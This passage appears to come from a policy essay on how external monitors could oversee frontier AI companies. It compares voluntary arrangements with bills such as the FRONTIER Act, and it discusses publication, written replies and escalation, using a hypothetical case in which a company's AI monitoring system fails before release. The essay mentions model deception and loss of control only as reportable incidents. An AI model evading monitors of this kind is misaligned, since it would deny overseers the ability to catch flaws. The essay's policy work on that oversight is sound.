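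A voluntary monitor can also start sooner. Outside investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the events they were examining ended. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and the first compulsory audits are due about 18 months later.

Enforcement power also requires definitions, which are hard to write for a fast-changing technology. The Illinois law makes companies report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They would not have to report that a monitoring system failed a test, as in the invented case.

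The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill with a similar problem, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. A monitor that cannot impose penalties can investigate such an event without first deciding its legal category.

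Finally, companies are more willing to join an arrangement when its monitor has no enforcement power. A law can remove this advantage by making membership compulsory, but only within its jurisdiction. For an agreement between American and Chinese developers, a monitor without enforcement power may be the only kind both sides will admit.

These arguments are strongest when a company wants to fix a flaw, and weaker when it understands the flaw but would rather not pay to fix it. The absence of a penalty also doesn't guarantee candour. Australia, for example, did not hear about a breach in June until September.

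### Free delay and free exit

In the hypothetical case, the company saves $42 million by releasing on time, and a monitor without enforcement power cannot make it give any of that back. The monitor can threaten the company's reputation, but only if it is allowed to publish its findings and people care about them. If the company promises a repair and then postpones it for three months, it faces no further penalty, and the agents remain unmonitored during the delay.

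The present federal system is voluntary, and a release goes ahead unless the company stops it. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would change that default. Companies would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models for 30 days before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency could extend this by another 30 days, and that release would generally depend on the company carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

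With that default, a company that drags out a repair delays its own product, so it has a reason to fix the flaw quickly. The deadline gives the agency a reason to work quickly too. The drawback is that safe models also have to wait. If each day of delay costs $3 million, a 30-day review that finds nothing costs the company $90 million, unless it can run the review alongside work it had to do anyway.

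A company can also leave a voluntary arrangement without penalty. If it dislikes a finding, it can decline to renew the agreement and say that it has chosen another evaluator. Outsiders may not be able to tell such a departure from an ordinary change of supplier. A company can escape EU law only by giving up its European customers, and most would probably stay rather than lose that revenue.

Leaving could have consequences for a company even without a law. The members could agree that anyone who withdraws must give 90 days' notice and let the monitor finish its open investigations. They could also let the monitor announce the withdrawal and list the findings that the company had not resolved. A company could still break this agreement, but the public would know it had left.

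### Powers short of punishment

A monitor can have considerably more influence without being able to fine or halt anyone. The most detailed attempt at this is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the US House of Representatives has not passed. It would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

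These verifiers could not punish a developer. They would resemble non-binding monitors, except that the law would guarantee their access and the government would read their reports.

The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that one of its main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. Trahan's outline would let them keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast had found no new text by 26 November. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes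 the timing and scope of any AI law uncertain.

The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which creates the same temptation as in Gujarat. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, while fixed rules would go out of date. Competition could also reward the most lenient verifier. To deter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out not to be adequately safe. The verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This resembles Tirole's proposal to reward a supervisor for reporting bad news, although the verifier's only reward is staying in business.

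**Publication by right.** Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep control over the text. In the invented case, a quarterly report could arrive almost three months late. A monitor would also need the right to issue a short notice at any time, saying that it had found a serious problem that the company had not yet fixed.

Somebody other than the developer should settle disputes about redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish the report within 30 days and could remove trade secrets and security details. Federal and state law officers could then ask the Commerce Department to check whether it had removed too much. The parties to a joint commitment without government backing could appoint a retired judge or a trusted expert to make that check.

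**Compulsory replies.** A company that must answer in writing cannot silently ignore a finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 14 days after a regular report to describe what it had done or planned to do about each recommendation. The verifier would have seven days to say whether this was adequate, and the government would receive that opinion. A company that missed its deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This part of the bill does not directly penalise a company for rejecting a recommendation, although later rules could require repairs in some circumstances.

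Members of a voluntary agreement could adopt the same timetable without the fine. This would be a small burden on them, and it would give the monitor a record of promises to check on its next visit. But in the invented case, the company could reply within 14 days that it planned to repair the system a week after releasing the model.

**Escalation to the board** is the quickest step for a company to adopt, since it needs no law and need not reveal any secrets. The company could give the monitor the right to call a director the same day if an executive refused to act on a serious finding. Directors might still approve the release, but they would have to take responsibility for it and could not later claim ignorance. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this step for findings that are serious or remain unresolved. Escalation works only if the directors are independent enough to overrule management.

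**Escalation to government.** The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. In the invented case, that would leave four days before the release. The Secretary could suspend the model's release or its use inside the company. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties could therefore reach $140 million over the 14-day repair, compared with the $42 million the company would save by not waiting.

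The threshold is high, however. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A broken monitoring system might not create an imminent risk of that size. In that case, the verifier would have up to seven days to send a special report if the flaw overturned its earlier approval. The government might receive the report on the day of the release and have no emergency power to use.

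A lower reporting threshold would catch more of these cases, but employees might say less if they thought any mistake could reach the government. One compromise would be to give the company a few days to deal with a serious flaw privately, and to require the monitor to report it if the company decided to release the model without fixing it. Engineers could then discuss mistakes fairly freely, and the company would know, before it decided, that the government would hear about a flaw left unfixed.
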